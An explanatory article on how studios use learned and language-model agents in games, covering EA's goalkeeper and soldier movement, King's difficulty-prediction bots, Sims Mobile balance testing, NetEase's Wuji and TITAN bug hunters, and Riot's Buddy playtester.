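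A complaint about *FC 27* shows how long a fix can take. Players said that shots at the near post, the one closer to the shooter, went in too often. The game began rolling out on 18 September 2026 (Lopes, *EA SPORTS FC 27*, 2026), and Output Lag's *EA FC 27’s first gameplay patch lands mid-November* (2026) reported on 28 October that EA was still investigating shot accuracy and goalkeeper positioning. The studio had left the gameplay unchanged for the first month so that players could adapt to it. It also wanted to be careful because changing one system affects others.

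EA released the fix on 26 November, about ten weeks after the game came out. It gave goalkeepers stronger starting angles and more reliable reactions to near-post threats, and made shots from tight angles less accurate (EA, 2026). EA did not say whether the learned policy was involved or had been retrained. But if a learned goalkeeper had been the cause, cutting retraining from a day to four hours would have barely shortened the ten-week wait. Most of that time went on deciding whether there was a problem and how far to change the game.

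A studio can often deal with an exploit without changing the agent, as the second half of the fix does. Making the shot less accurate protects every goalkeeper, learned or hand-written, and cannot cause a network to forget what it has learned.

### Soldiers who walk more naturally

EA also tried learned movement for computer-controlled soldiers in *Battlefield 6*. The existing soldiers follow routes from the navigation mesh, so they often move rigidly and fail to react to their surroundings. The learned policy again replaced only one part of the system, and the existing code still handled aiming and shooting.

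The agent had to get from a random starting point to a random destination. It gained reward for getting closer and lost reward for running into obstacles. Up to 240 agents could train at once on a version of the game without graphics. This produced enough data for the team to use the steadier PPO algorithm instead of SAC. Training took about two hours.

The slow part here was finding out what surrounded the soldier. One method cast 24 rays in a circle, which took 27 microseconds. The other used a map of 50 by 50 squares, centred on the soldier, that marked open ground, obstacles and the destination. The game prepared the information for this map when it started, so building the map took only 14 microseconds, and agents trained with it performed about as well as those trained with rays. However, the map is flat and fixed, so it cannot represent buildings with several floors, moving obstacles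 or blown-up walls.

Soldiers with learned movement won 11 of 20 one-on-one fights against the hand-written AI. Sestini and colleagues conclude that the two performed similarly, but 20 fights are too few to establish that. The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The fights do show that the learned movement could work with shooting code that had not been trained alongside it. The researchers judged the learned routes smoother and more human-like, but did not report asking players.

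### Racing without ramming

Sony faced a similar problem with GT Sophy, a learned driver for its *Gran Turismo* racing games. Sony AI's *Gaming & Interactive Agents* credits the driver with strategy and sportsmanship, and describes research on agents for settings with informal rules. Racing is one such setting. Pushing another car off the track can gain a place, so a reward for getting ahead would encourage it unless the reward also included a penalty for doing so.

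In *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wurman and colleagues therefore penalized the agent for collisions, with a further penalty for hitting a car from behind. It is hard to decide how to count contact that is the other driver's fault. An agent that loses points for every touch may learn to give way to anyone who drives at it, which human players could exploit. Penalizing the agent only when it is to blame requires someone to write a rule for blame, and the agent may find contact that the rule does not cover. EA's penalty for restless movement was simpler because it depended only on what the goalkeeper did.

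Sony also released its agent more gradually. GT Sophy first appeared in *Gran Turismo 7* in February 2023 as a limited-time special mode, and a newer version returned as a permanent opponent that November. A trial period gives the studio a planned date to withdraw the agent and change it. EA put its goalkeeper into every *FC 26* match on supported machines from the start, but used hand-written code instead in situations where a mistake would be most obvious.

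## Candy Crush Saga and The Sims Mobile: agents that measure difficulty and balance

EA wanted its goalkeeper to look human because people play against it. An agent that measures difficulty also has to play like a person, mistakes included, because designers use its results in place of players' results.

King's *Candy Crush Saga* shows why a studio might want such an agent. Players swap neighbouring candies to line up matching ones and must reach a goal within a limited number of moves. *Candy Crush is using AI to help solve puzzles* (Parvini, 2025) reports that the game had more than 18,700 levels in May 2025. King measures difficulty mainly by the pass rate, the percentage of attempts that succeed. At a pass rate of 25%, players need four attempts on average. Todd Green, who runs the franchise, told Parvini that King cannot have many players test the newest levels before release, so it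 has to get their difficulty right from the start.

A hard level can be good for the studio. King's Xavier Guardiola said in a talk, covered in mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*, that level 65 was originally going to be the last in the game and was too hard, but that it has earned more money than any other level. An agent can estimate how often players will fail a level, but the studio has to decide what failure rate it wants.

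### Predicting the move a player would make

King's earlier approach was Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the program tries possible moves and plays on from each, largely at random, to see how well it turns out. It runs more trials on moves that have gone well so far, then makes the most promising one. *Crushing Candy Crush* (2017), a thesis by Erik Poromaa, tested whether this method could predict players' average success rate. Tree search needs no recordings of players, but it is slow because it repeats these trials before every move. It also looks for good moves, which may not be the ones people make.

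The method King's team published in 2018 used imitation learning instead. *Simulating Human Game Play for Level Difficulty Estimation with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes the training data, in which each example pairs a *Candy Crush* board with the move a player made there. Training raises the probability the network gives to the player's move. If 70 out of 100 players make the same swap on similar boards, the network should learn to give that swap a probability of about 70%.

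Slides by King's Sahar Asadi (2019) show a network with 144 outputs, which matches the number of neighbouring pairs of squares on a full nine-by-nine board. In the slides' example, one move has a probability of 94% and two others have 5% and 1%.

To predict the difficulty of a new level, the studio goes through four steps:

1. The agent plays many existing levels repeatedly, and the studio records its success rate on each.
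2. The studio fits a formula that converts the agent's success rates into those of real players on the same levels.
3. The agent plays the new level many times.
4. The formula converts its success rate into a prediction for players.

The conversion is necessary because even an agent that predicts moves well can succeed much more often than people do. Suppose a level requires ten good moves in a row, and 70% of players find each one. An agent that always makes the most popular move gets all ten right every time, but fewer than 3% of players do if their mistakes are independent.

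King's team found that the network's results followed players' success rates more closely than tree search's did, and that the network needed only a fraction of the computing time. Designers could get an estimate for a new level in under a minute, whereas human playtesting had taken seven days for each batch of 15 levels. The team had also used the agent for more than a year on over 1,000 new levels, and reported that its accuracy stayed stable.

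A network trained on all players' moves blends different ways of playing. In a thesis that King co-supervised, Anghileri (2018) trained agents on separate groups of players. This reduced the mean absolute error (the average gap between prediction and result) by 13% compared with a single agent, so an error of 5 percentage points would fall to about 4.4.

### What King says about using the agent

Since 2024, Asadi has described in several interviews how King uses the agent in its daily work. In mobilegamer.biz's *How King balances human and AI-powered design in Candy Crush Saga*, Asadi says that bots play each level thousands of times before release. Designers receive figures on the level's difficulty and on how often the game has to reshuffle the board. They then decide whether the level plays as they intended, and change it if it doesn't.

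Thousands of runs give a very precise estimate of the agent's own success rate. If that rate is really 20%, an estimate from 100 runs will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and one from 4,000 runs by about 0.6. But extra runs don't reduce the difference between the agent and a person, so if the agent plays a certain kind of level too well, its success rate will still be misleading, however precisely it is measured.

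King has also built a tool that changes levels automatically. A designer sets the criteria, the tool looks for versions that meet them, and the designer picks from the best. Designers can reject a suggestion and explain why, and King uses these explanations to improve the tool. In GamesIndustry.biz's *How King is using AI to speed up development*, Asadi says designers now make 95% fewer manual changes and adjusting a level is 50% faster. The interview doesn't explain how King measured these figures.

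The agent's accuracy matters more when the tool changes levels automatically. Suppose a designer wants a pass rate of 30%, and the tool produces hundreds of versions, most of which have a true pass rate of around 15%. The versions that the agent rates at 30% will include some that really are at 30%, but also many harder ones whose pass rates it has overestimated, because harder versions are so common. The chosen levels would then tend to be harder than the designer wanted. King could detect this by comparing the agent's predictions with players' results after release, separately for levels that the tool has changed. Asadi does not give such a comparison in either interview.

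### When a better player is a worse measure

An agent trained only to win does not need recordings of players, which makes it attractive for a new game. The trouble is that it may find different things difficult. Suppose level A contains a trap. The obvious first match uses up a special candy that the player needs later, and four out of five players fall for it. Level B has no trap but depends heavily on luck, and in 15% of attempts the falling candies make it impossible. The pass rates in this invented example are:

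| Who plays | Level A | Level B | Level that appears easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 20% | 50% | B |
| Strong agent | 98% | 85% | A |
| Weaker agent | 10% | 35% | B |

The strong agent has learned to avoid the trap, so it fails only through bad luck. Its scores put the two levels in the wrong order, and any formula that predicts higher player scores from higher agent scores will keep them in that order.

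The weaker agent passes both levels less often than players do, but it ranks the levels correctly by difficulty. Suppose that on existing levels, players' pass rates are about 1.2 times the weaker agent's, plus 8 percentage points. That formula converts the agent's pass rates of 10% and 35% into the players' rates of 20% and 50%.

Kristensen, Valdivia and Burelli (2023) found something similar in *Lily's Garden*, a puzzle game by Tactile Games in which players tap groups of pieces of the same colour. Their paper, *Estimating Player Completion Rate in Mobile Puzzle Games Using Reinforcement Learning*, compared RL agents with about 900,000 players. One agent trained on the game's first hundred levels, another trained from scratch on the level being tested, and a third did both. The third agent played best, but its results matched players' results worst, even worse than those of an agent that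 tapped at random. The agent trained only on the first hundred levels was the weakest of the three and matched players best.

Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the strongest agent had memorised some levels while it was still learning others. Its results would then depend more on how far its training had progressed on each level than on how hard the level was for people.

They also found that the agent's best runs were more informative than its average. The researchers let the agent continue past the normal move limit and counted the moves it needed to finish. For each level, they took the longest run among roughly the best 5%, which would be the fiftieth shortest of 1,000 runs, and divided its length by the level's move limit. The average is less reliable because a few unlucky runs can go on for a very long time. For example, if nineteen runs take 20 moves and one takes 100, the average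 is 24.

This comparison used only 20 new levels and nine earlier ones, and measured only whether the agent and the players ranked the levels similarly. A designer could learn from it that a level is probably among the hardest tenth, but not that 22% of attempts will succeed.

### From simulated pass rates to human ones

Researchers at Aalto University and Rovio, the maker of *Angry Birds*, tried to predict the actual percentages. Roohi, Relas and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players*, used 168 levels of the puzzle game *Angry Birds Dream Blast* and data from 95,266 players. They trained a separate RL agent on each level, which took an average of 60 hours per level. They then fitted a linear regression:

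$$\hat{p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the predicted pass rate for players, and the sixteen $x$ values describe the agent's results on the level, including how often it passed, how much of the goal it completed, and how many moves it had left. The regression fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to levels that people have already played.

The extra measurements were useful because the agent rarely passed the later levels within the normal move limit. Two levels that it never passes both have a pass rate of zero, but it may complete 80% of the goal on one and 20% on the other.

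The regression's predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on levels that had not been used to fit it. A level with a predicted pass rate of 40% could therefore easily have an actual pass rate of 30% or 50%. The predictions may be accurate enough to spot a level that is far too hard, but not to make fine adjustments.

The study also defines the pass rate differently from King. It divides 1 by the number of attempts each player needed and averages the results. If one player passes on the first attempt and another on the fourth, the pass rate is the average of 1 and 0.25, or 62.5%. King's definition gives 40%, because the two players passed twice in five attempts. A studio that compares error figures from different games needs to check which definition each figure uses.

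The same group tested whether an agent's best runs predict players' results better than all its runs do, an idea Kristensen's team had first presented in 2020. In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players*, Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2021) found that this was true for two measurements. The number of moves left predicted players' results best when they used the agent's top 15% of runs, and the share of the goal completed predicted them best when they used the top 5%. But the agent's pass rate worked best when they averaged it over all runs.

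They also combined the RL agent with tree search, which made it a much stronger player. On the five hardest levels, the pass rate rose from less than 1% to between 15% and 60%. Adding the features from the best runs reduced the root-mean-square error in the predicted pass rate from about 14 to 12 percentage points.

Greater skill helped in *Angry Birds Dream Blast*, but the most skilful agent was the worst guide to difficulty in *Lily's Garden*. One likely reason is that an agent can be too weak or too strong to measure difficulty well. If it fails every hard level or has mastered them all, its pass rate cannot distinguish a hard level from a nearly impossible one.

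### Skill, style and The Sims Mobile

In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) distinguish skill from style. They define skill as how efficiently an agent completes its task. Style, which they admit is vaguer, is how a player engages with the game and what makes it enjoyable. In a shooter, for example, one player attacks everybody, another waits with a sniper rifle, and a third explores and avoids fighting. Two players can be equally skilled and still use different parts of the game. An agent with inhuman reactions or memory may have a style that no person could copy.

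Agents don't need to play like humans to answer some questions about balance, as EA's work on *The Sims Mobile* shows. Players guide characters through everyday life, including jobs and relationships. Actions take time and use resources such as energy, and the game has no fixed goal. Before release, the designers wanted to know whether some careers or relationships took much more effort than others.

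EA first connected an agent to The Sims Mobile itself, but the agent had to wait for animations and navigate menus. The game kept its adjustable numbers, such as costs and rewards, in separate files. *Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents* (de Mesentier Silva, Borovikov and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team instead used these files to rebuild the relevant rules as a small program without graphics, which carried out actions about a thousand times faster.

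The agent in this simulator used A* search instead of learning. A* is a standard method for finding the shortest route to a goal. It looks ahead through possible sequences of actions, starting with those that a scoring formula rates as most promising. The team wrote a formula for each of the designers' questions and limited the search to 2,000 game states per decision, which kept each decision to a second or less.

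One question was whether friendship, romance and rivalry took similar effort. Each relationship consists of five events that the player must complete in order. Over 1,000 simulated games, the second romance event took an average of 13 actions, while friendship and rivalry events took three or four. The designers found that it required about twice as much experience as the second friendship or rivalry event, and they adjusted it in later versions.

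The agent also exposed a fault in the barista career. In one event it did a few actions, then stopped and let the clock run out. This was the best strategy available under the game's rules, though it looked like a failure to play properly. Reaching the second step of the event took more than twice as much work as reaching the first but gave exactly the same reward. The game team traced this to a mistake in the numbers and fixed it.

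The designers had to use more judgment with other results. Buying career objects, such as better equipment, reduced the number of actions by 26% in the culinary career but by only 5% in the barista career. The designers made the objects more useful and easier to get. The careers also required different amounts of effort, but the designers had intended this and did not change it.

The team also compared two versions of the game with different resource rules. The culinary career took 327 actions over eight sessions in the first version and 1,643 actions over 94 sessions in the second. Waits between sessions averaged about six hours in the first version and 45 minutes in the second. If those averages apply to this career, a player would spend about 42 hours waiting in the first version and 70 in the second. The second version is slower but gives players a reason to check the game all day. The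 simulation cannot determine which version people would prefer.

De Mesentier Silva and colleagues deliberately excluded the inefficient choices that people make, which is reasonable when designers want to know the least effort a goal requires. Because its search was limited, though, the agent may sometimes have missed the best route, and in the medical career it did worse than the agent connected to the real game.

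Its figures are less useful for predicting how long ordinary players will take. A player who likes decorating a house or chatting to neighbours may happily take three times as many actions. The separate simulator also cannot reveal bugs in the real game's code, because it does not run that code.

### An agent's mistake as a question for players

An agent can be useful even when it fails for reasons that do not apply to people. Zhao and colleagues trained RL agents on the opening of another mobile game, which takes an expert about five minutes. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 0.1 for doing nothing, and lost 1 for attempting something impossible, such as upgrading a building without enough resources.

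When the agents had only the information that a player could see or remember, they sometimes kept trying the same impossible action, because a failed attempt changed almost nothing in the game and so the policy chose that action again. A person would presumably have given up sooner, but the behaviour made the team wonder whether people also had trouble seeing what they could do. The designers asked for more feedback from human players and concluded that the game needed clearer visual cues.

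Here the agent's results suggested a problem and people confirmed it. That requires much less confidence in the agent than King's use of one to predict a pass rate, because the designers would only have lost some time with human testers if the alarm had been false.

### When can a simulated player stand in for a real one?

Luo and colleagues argue that a comparison between agents and people has to suit the decision it informs. Moving through a level much as players do is evidence that an agent behaves like a player, but finding out whether players will understand the controls requires people to use them. An agent that predicts pass rates accurately can be useless for judging whether a level is fun.

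*Comparative Analysis of GAT and BERT for Human-Like Playtesting* (Fragkedaki, Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that King's researchers use. One measures how often the agent chooses the same move as the player, and the other measures how closely its success rates follow players' success rates. An agent can do well on the first test and badly on the second. If it matches players on 29 moves out of 30 but avoids the one mistake that most of them make, it will make the level look much easier than it is.

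Imitation learning depends on recordings, which is a particular problem when King introduces a new kind of obstacle, because the network has to choose moves based on situations that may be quite different. Fragkedaki and colleagues acknowledge that existing models need continual adjustment as the game gains features. The older networks also treat the board as a grid, although some features connect squares that are far apart, so the researchers tried two designs that represent the relationships between pieces more flexibly. These did better on difficult boards, but they still lack recordings of new obstacles.

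RL agents can practise on new content without recordings of human play, but converting their results into predictions of difficulty for players still requires player data. In *Difficulty Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games*, Kristensen and Burelli (2024) fitted models on the first 400 levels of *Lily's Garden* and predicted the average number of attempts on the next 99. The models beat a constant guess of 3.23 attempts per level only when they included the agents' results; a description of the board and information about the players were not enough.

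Even the better models overestimated the difficulty of easy levels and underestimated that of hard ones. This is a serious weakness for a designer who mainly wants to find the levels where players will get stuck. A model might predict five attempts for a level that takes seven, making the level seem less urgent than it is.

The player population can change as well as the game. *Personalized Game Difficulty Prediction* (2022) points out that the average player is often neither representative nor the player a studio most needs to predict. Suppose 50 beginners and 50 experienced players each try a level once, and 10% of the beginners and 70% of the experienced players pass. The overall pass rate is 40%, which describes neither group. If 30 of the beginners then quit the game, the pass rate among the remaining 70 players is about 53%, so the level looks easier even though it hasn't changed.

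Roohi, Relas and colleagues built this effect into their *Angry Birds* study. They simulated 2,000 players with different amounts of skill, persistence and tendency to get bored. A player's skill varies randomly and grows a little after each failure, and the player passes when it reaches the level's difficulty. Players who need more attempts than their persistence allows give up, and some quit out of boredom after passing. The players who reach the next level are therefore more persistent on average.

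The simulation hardly changed the pass-rate predictions, but it reduced the average error in predicted churn from 0.87 to 0.61 percentage points. Churn here is the share of players who stop playing for at least a week after trying a level. When the researchers replaced the agents' difficulty estimates with real players' pass rates, the mean squared error for churn fell by a further 71%. Much of the remaining error therefore came from the game-playing agents and not from the simple population model.

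Roohi and colleagues recommend collecting new player data and refitting the simulation when a studio releases new levels, especially if they play differently from the old ones. King can get this data soon after release because millions of people play its levels. A studio with an unreleased game has no such data, so it would need to have people play at least a sample of levels, including some with each new feature, before relying on the agent for the rest.

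## Online role-playing games: bug hunting with Wuji and TITAN

A level of *Candy Crush Saga* lasts a few minutes and ends in a pass or a fail. In a massively multiplayer online role-playing game, thousands of players share one persistent world, and a quest may require a character to travel across it to talk, trade and fight in a particular order. A playtesting agent has to play well enough to get deep into such a quest, and the testing system has to recognise bugs when they occur. Researchers working with the Chinese publisher NetEase have tried two very different agents: Wuji (2019), which trains a population of policies, and TITAN (2025), which uses a language model without training it.

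### Four kinds of bug, and who writes the rules

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Wuji*, began by studying 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games. They used these bugs to derive four test oracles, which are automatic ways of deciding that something is a bug. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* reviewed 166 papers and found that few of them present or even discuss an oracle.

*Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* lists the four kinds of bug that Wuji looks for:

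- crashes, where the game stops working
- stuck states, where the agent can no longer win
- balance problems, where the game is too easy or too hard
- logic errors, where the game reaches an invalid state

A rule for detecting crashes works in any game, and a rule for detecting stuck states can be as simple as a time limit. To detect balance problems, somebody has to choose limits such as the shortest plausible time for a quest or the most health a monster should have.

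Logic errors take the most work to check for. In one NetEase tank game, a repair skill for friendly tanks also repaired any enemy within range. A program can easily check for this, but only after someone writes the rule that the skill must not repair enemies. A large game has thousands of such rules, and designers have never written many of them down. *World of Bugs* (2022) adds that bugs involving progression, story or complex interactions are hard to identify with rules at all.

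### One cycle of Wuji

One cycle of Wuji's evolutionary search goes roughly like this:

1. Every policy in the population plays the game while the oracles check for bugs. It gets one score for progress towards winning and another for exploring new states.
2. The program makes new policies by mixing the network weights of existing ones and adding small random changes.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the new policies for a while, so that they do not depend on lucky changes alone.
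4. The program compares old and new policies on both scores, keeps the best and starts again.

The last step is not a simple ranking, because neither score takes priority. Suppose four policies attempt a quest with ten steps (invented figures):

| Policy | Quest steps completed | Different states visited | Does another policy beat it on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 40 | No |
| B | 5 | 120 | No |
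| C | 4 | 90 | Yes, B does |
| D | 1 | 200 | No |

The program drops C first. It can keep D, which does very badly at the quest, because no other policy has explored as much of the game. A later mixture of A and D might get far into the quest and then leave the usual path, where earlier testing is more likely to have missed a bug.

### What Wuji found and missed

Zheng and colleagues tested Wuji on a simple maze game and on two commercial games, L10 and NSH. NSH stands for the Chinese title of NetEase's *Justice Online*. In the commercial games, Wuji found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed.

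In a later test, researchers put 76 bugs that NetEase had already fixed back into five of its games. They ran Wuji and four simpler testing methods for 12 hours and repeated each run five times. The table shows the average share of bugs that three of the methods found.

| Type of bug | Number planted | Random actions | One RL agent with a curiosity reward | Wuji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10 | 18% | 36% | 22% |
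| Stuck | 7 | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| Logic | 39 | 18% | 22% | 25% |
| Balance | 15 | 7% | 15% | 15% |
| Display | 5 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| All | 76 | 15% | 23% | 23% |

Wuji averaged 17.6 bugs per run and the single curious agent averaged 17.2, so evolution added little to the total. All five methods missed 36 of the bugs in every run.

The test conditions also made bugs easier to recognise than they would be in practice. The researchers already knew the 76 bugs when they wrote the oracles, and for a stuck bug the oracle could check for the exact condition that triggers it. A miss therefore nearly always means that the agent never reached the bug. A studio looking for unknown bugs would not have such specific checks, so it would also miss some bugs that its agent triggered.

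The learned agents missed several bugs because of how they were rewarded. In a tower-defence game, the displayed attack strength should fall to zero when the player destroys all their own towers, but it stayed at 10. Only random actions exposed this bug, because the learned agents gained reward for building towers and lost it for destroying them. Only the learned agents found bugs in skills that become available in the last 45 seconds, because an agent has to play well to last that long.

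*Agents in the Sandbox* (2025), a paper on reproducing crashes in *Minecraft*, criticizes Wuji as limited to predefined areas of a game and a narrow set of actions.

### One quest through TITAN

Wuji's other drawback is that it needs training. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a popular online game may go through more than three internal releases in a day, and that an agent that needs training for each task cannot keep up. The paper's system, TITAN, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o without further training and adds four modules around it.

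To see what each module does, suppose a quest asks the player to give a lantern to a ferryman at the harbour. (The quest is invented, but the mechanisms are TITAN's.)

The first module condenses the state of the game. The raw data include coordinates, timers, the inventory and every nearby character, which may be too much text for the model, and the model may also misinterpret raw numbers. Professional testers and designers therefore helped choose which facts matter and how to group them. For instance, health below 20% becomes "low". In the lantern quest, the condensed state might include high health, the lantern in the inventory and the ferryman nearby.

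This makes decisions easier but can hide a fault. If a potion restores 30 health points when it should restore 50, and health counts as "medium" both before and after, the model's description of the character does not change.

Next, TITAN narrows down the actions. It has templates for moving, talking, attacking, using an item, picking something up and exploring. It uses expert rules and the game's documentation to recommend about five actions to the model. In this example, they might include walking to the ferryman, talking to him and using the lantern. The model may choose something else, but TITAN's algorithm replaces any action that breaks a feasibility rule. If the rules forbid attacking during a conversation, TITAN will never discover that an attack at that moment crashes the game. EA's agents found the missing wall by trying actions that looked equally pointless.

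If the character keeps talking to the ferryman and the quest does not advance for 20 actions, the third module pauses normal play and sends the model a longer prompt with the recent actions and the current state. The model has to answer what could be wrong, what to try next and whether this looks like a bug. The prompt also contains hints about the game, including one that a certain label in the quest link means the player must hand over a gift after the conversation. With that hint, the model would probably try giving the lantern. TITAN also records which actions made no progress in earlier runs, so that it can try others next time.

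If giving the lantern fails too, the diagnosis module reports the quest as possibly stuck. The report lists the goal, the attempted actions, the model's explanation and supporting evidence such as screenshots. Two simpler oracles run alongside this one. One records crashes, and the other compares the duration of each action and quest with earlier runs, flagging, for example, an action that usually takes one second but took ten. The first time TITAN plays a quest, the duration oracle has no earlier runs to compare it with.

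A "stuck" report may only mean that the model misunderstood the quest. Wang and colleagues give an overall false-alarm rate of 30%, which they attribute mostly to state descriptions that did not fit the game properly. If that rate is the share of reports that are wrong, testers have to discard three in every ten.

None of these three oracles would catch a ferryman who pays the reward twice, because the quest finishes on time and nothing crashes. The algorithm also refers "logic anomalies" to an expert, but Wang and colleagues do not explain how TITAN detects them. Presumably the model compares the quest description with what happened.

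### TITAN against Wuji and a plain language model

Wang and colleagues chose ten quests from each of two commercial games, a martial-arts game for PC (Game A) and a mobile game with simpler controls (Game B). The quests contained bugs the developers had reported earlier, and neither TITAN nor the other automatic methods received any information about these bugs.

TITAN was compared with a new implementation of Wuji, three professional testers, and ReAct, a standard method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. ReAct also used GPT-4o, but it received the raw game state and no list of recommended actions.

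| | TITAN | ReAct | Wuji | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quests completed | 95% | 83% | 82% | 100% |
| States covered | 75% | 57% | 59% | 37% |
| Bugs found in Game A | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Bugs found in Game B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total minutes | 767 | 763 | 879 | 1,238 |

The coverage row averages the published results for the 20 quests, and its figures differ slightly from the paper's own averages. The bug counts for Game B are less reliable because they don't all match the paper's separate breakdown by type, which lists five bugs for ReAct, two for Wuji and one for the human testers. TITAN has six in both. TITAN's headline detection rate of 82% fits nine out of eleven bugs in Game A, and the paper gives no such rate for Game B.

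Eleven of the 15 bugs TITAN found were crashes, which would show up in any crash log. TITAN found more of them than the other methods did because it reached more of the places where the game crashed. The language model could have helped detect at most the other four bugs, two hangs and two logic errors, all in Game A. ReAct found one of the hangs, but Wuji and the human testers found none of the four. The comparison included no balance bugs, which Wuji has an oracle for and TITAN does not.

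Wuji also had little time to learn. It trained on each quest for at most 60 minutes, whereas in the test with 76 bugs, the learning methods' results settled only after about 12 hours. A short limit is reasonable if the game changes several times a day, but the result then shows only which tester is useful quickly. A fully trained Wuji might have found more.

To find out which modules mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the ten quests in Game A.

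| Version of TITAN | Quests completed | States covered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96% | 72% | 9 |
| Without the condensed state | 72% | 65% | 6 |
| Without the recommended actions | 88% | 61% | 8 |
| Without reflection | 90% | 55% | 7 |

The TITAN paper concludes that reflection contributes most. Reflection did contribute most to coverage, but removing the condensed state reduced quest completion far more than removing reflection did, and it also reduced the number of bugs found by more. Without the condensed state, TITAN even completed fewer quests than plain ReAct, which has none of the modules and completed 84% in this game. Some of these differences may be luck, since there were only five runs per quest. The remaining modules may also work badly with raw data.

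### Was the comparison with human testers fair?

In the table, professional testers found five bugs and TITAN found 15, but the test conditions explain at least part of the gap.

The instructions probably mattered most. The testers received task descriptions and game manuals, and Wang and colleagues write that they were "focused on completing the task efficiently", so they completed every quest and saw little else. Testers told to break the game would have played differently. TITAN's instructions balanced finishing the quest against visiting new states.

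The testers were experienced with the genre but new to both games. A studio's regular testers would know where a game that has been out for five or ten years tends to break. But TITAN had rules based on the knowledge of expert testers, and GPT-4o may have learned something about both games from players' guides. GPT-4o would not have that advantage with an unreleased game.

It is unclear how many attempts each tester made, because Wang and colleagues give the number as three in one place and five in another. Each tester played only some of the quests, whereas TITAN played every quest five times and could use what it had recorded in earlier runs. If a bug has a 30% chance of appearing in any one attempt, three attempts expose it about 66% of the time and five attempts about 83%.

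Times are also hard to compare. The human testers managed their own time and took about 60% longer than TITAN in total. But the published times are probably totals over several runs, since they include 210 minutes for Wuji on a quest with a 60-minute limit. The number of runs may differ between people and agents.

The scoring covered only crashes, hangs and logic errors, so a person who noticed a badly placed texture or a confusing instruction would have received no credit. The paper reports a 30% false-alarm rate for TITAN but none for people. The experiment is decent evidence that TITAN finds more bugs than people who are trying to finish a quest, but it provides little evidence about how TITAN compares with people who are hunting for bugs.

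### The four new bugs

Wang and colleagues report that TITAN found four previously unknown bugs, and they describe three:

- A missing file left walls and floors without collision, and the character could pass through them into an empty void.
- The game froze when the player used a certain item through a button on the screen. Using it from the inventory worked.
- A quest to defeat six enemies could finish after five.

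The second and third of the four bugs closely match bugs in the paper's comparison, which was supposed to include only bugs the developers had already reported. So it is unclear how many of the four were new.

The third is still the best argument for using a language model as an oracle. With rules like Wuji's, a developer would have to write a check that the quest doesn't end before the sixth enemy falls, and a similar check for every other quest. A language model can read the number six in the quest description and compare it with the fights in the log. This works only if the description is right. If the designers wanted six enemies but a writer typed "five", the description would match a quest that ended after five, and TITAN would find no mismatch to report.

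TITAN can also miss graphical faults. It takes screenshots only while it is reflecting, so a character with a missing face would go unnoticed as long as the quest ran smoothly. Such faults matter to players. Luo and colleagues cite a study of NetEase's bug reports which found that graphical glitches were frequent and that tests checking only for crashes missed them.

A newer language model alone does not remove the difficulty. *GBQA* tested several language models on 30 small games containing 124 planted bugs. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 48% of the bugs, though it is much newer than TITAN's GPT-4o. Models released since then may well do better.

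NetEase appears to use TITAN. Wang and colleagues write that eight game-testing pipelines have adopted it, and that it has found new bugs there and improved productivity. They give no figures for the bugs or the productivity gain, so another studio cannot work out how much testing time TITAN saves after people have checked its false alarms.

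## Riot Games' Buddy: language models as playtesters

TITAN depended on rules and templates that people prepared for the games under test. Buddy, which Maniar and Banatt built at Riot Games, the maker of *League of Legends*, uses ready-made parts where it can. It runs an off-the-shelf language model inside a coding-agent harness, a program that software developers use to run a model on long tasks. The harness carries out the model's tool calls, returns the results and keeps notes. The model received no walkthrough.

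Maniar and Banatt tried Buddy on Dogwood, Timbre Games' single-player fantasy role-playing game. The player explores, talks to characters, collects equipment and fights turn-based battles. Dogwood is an unpublished research game, so the models cannot have been trained on players' guides to it, whereas GPT-4o may have been trained on guides to the games in TITAN's test.

Dogwood was also easy to connect to the agent because its engine, Godot, lets developers readily replace and reload scripts. A team using Unreal Engine would have to build a script runner or recompile the game after each change. Somebody still had to write the agent's tools, a program to manage its sessions, and code inside Dogwood to carry out its actions. Maniar and Banatt expect this work to be quick in other games but don't report how long it took for Dogwood.

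### Playing through tools

Buddy gets most of its information from the game's internal data rather than from the screen. The tools for looking around, walking and talking each return what happened. If the model sends the character to a mill and a fence blocks the way, the tool returns a failure and the character's position, so the model can try another route. The model can also request a screenshot, which it mostly does when it gets stuck.

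The agent can write short Python programs that combine several tools. To find a particular enemy, for example, it can look at the map, list the likely places, and write a loop that visits each one and checks who is there. The tools list only what is close to the character, so it has to search much as a player would.

A goal stays active until the model marks it complete. If the model ends its turn before then, the program around it sends a new prompt telling it to continue. In one run, the model twice stopped to write a summary while the main quest was unfinished, and it resumed after the prompt each time.

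### Twelve complete games in fourteen runs

In the main trials, the only instruction was to win the game. A complete run had to pass 18 milestones, 11 in the main quest and 7 in another quest called Hero's Path.

| Model | Complete runs | Minutes per complete run | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 of 4 | 22–31 | $0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 3 | 38–116 | $0.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 2 | 24–28 | $13.60 |
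| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 of 2 | 37–99 | $0.54 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1 of 2 | 155 | $0.49 |

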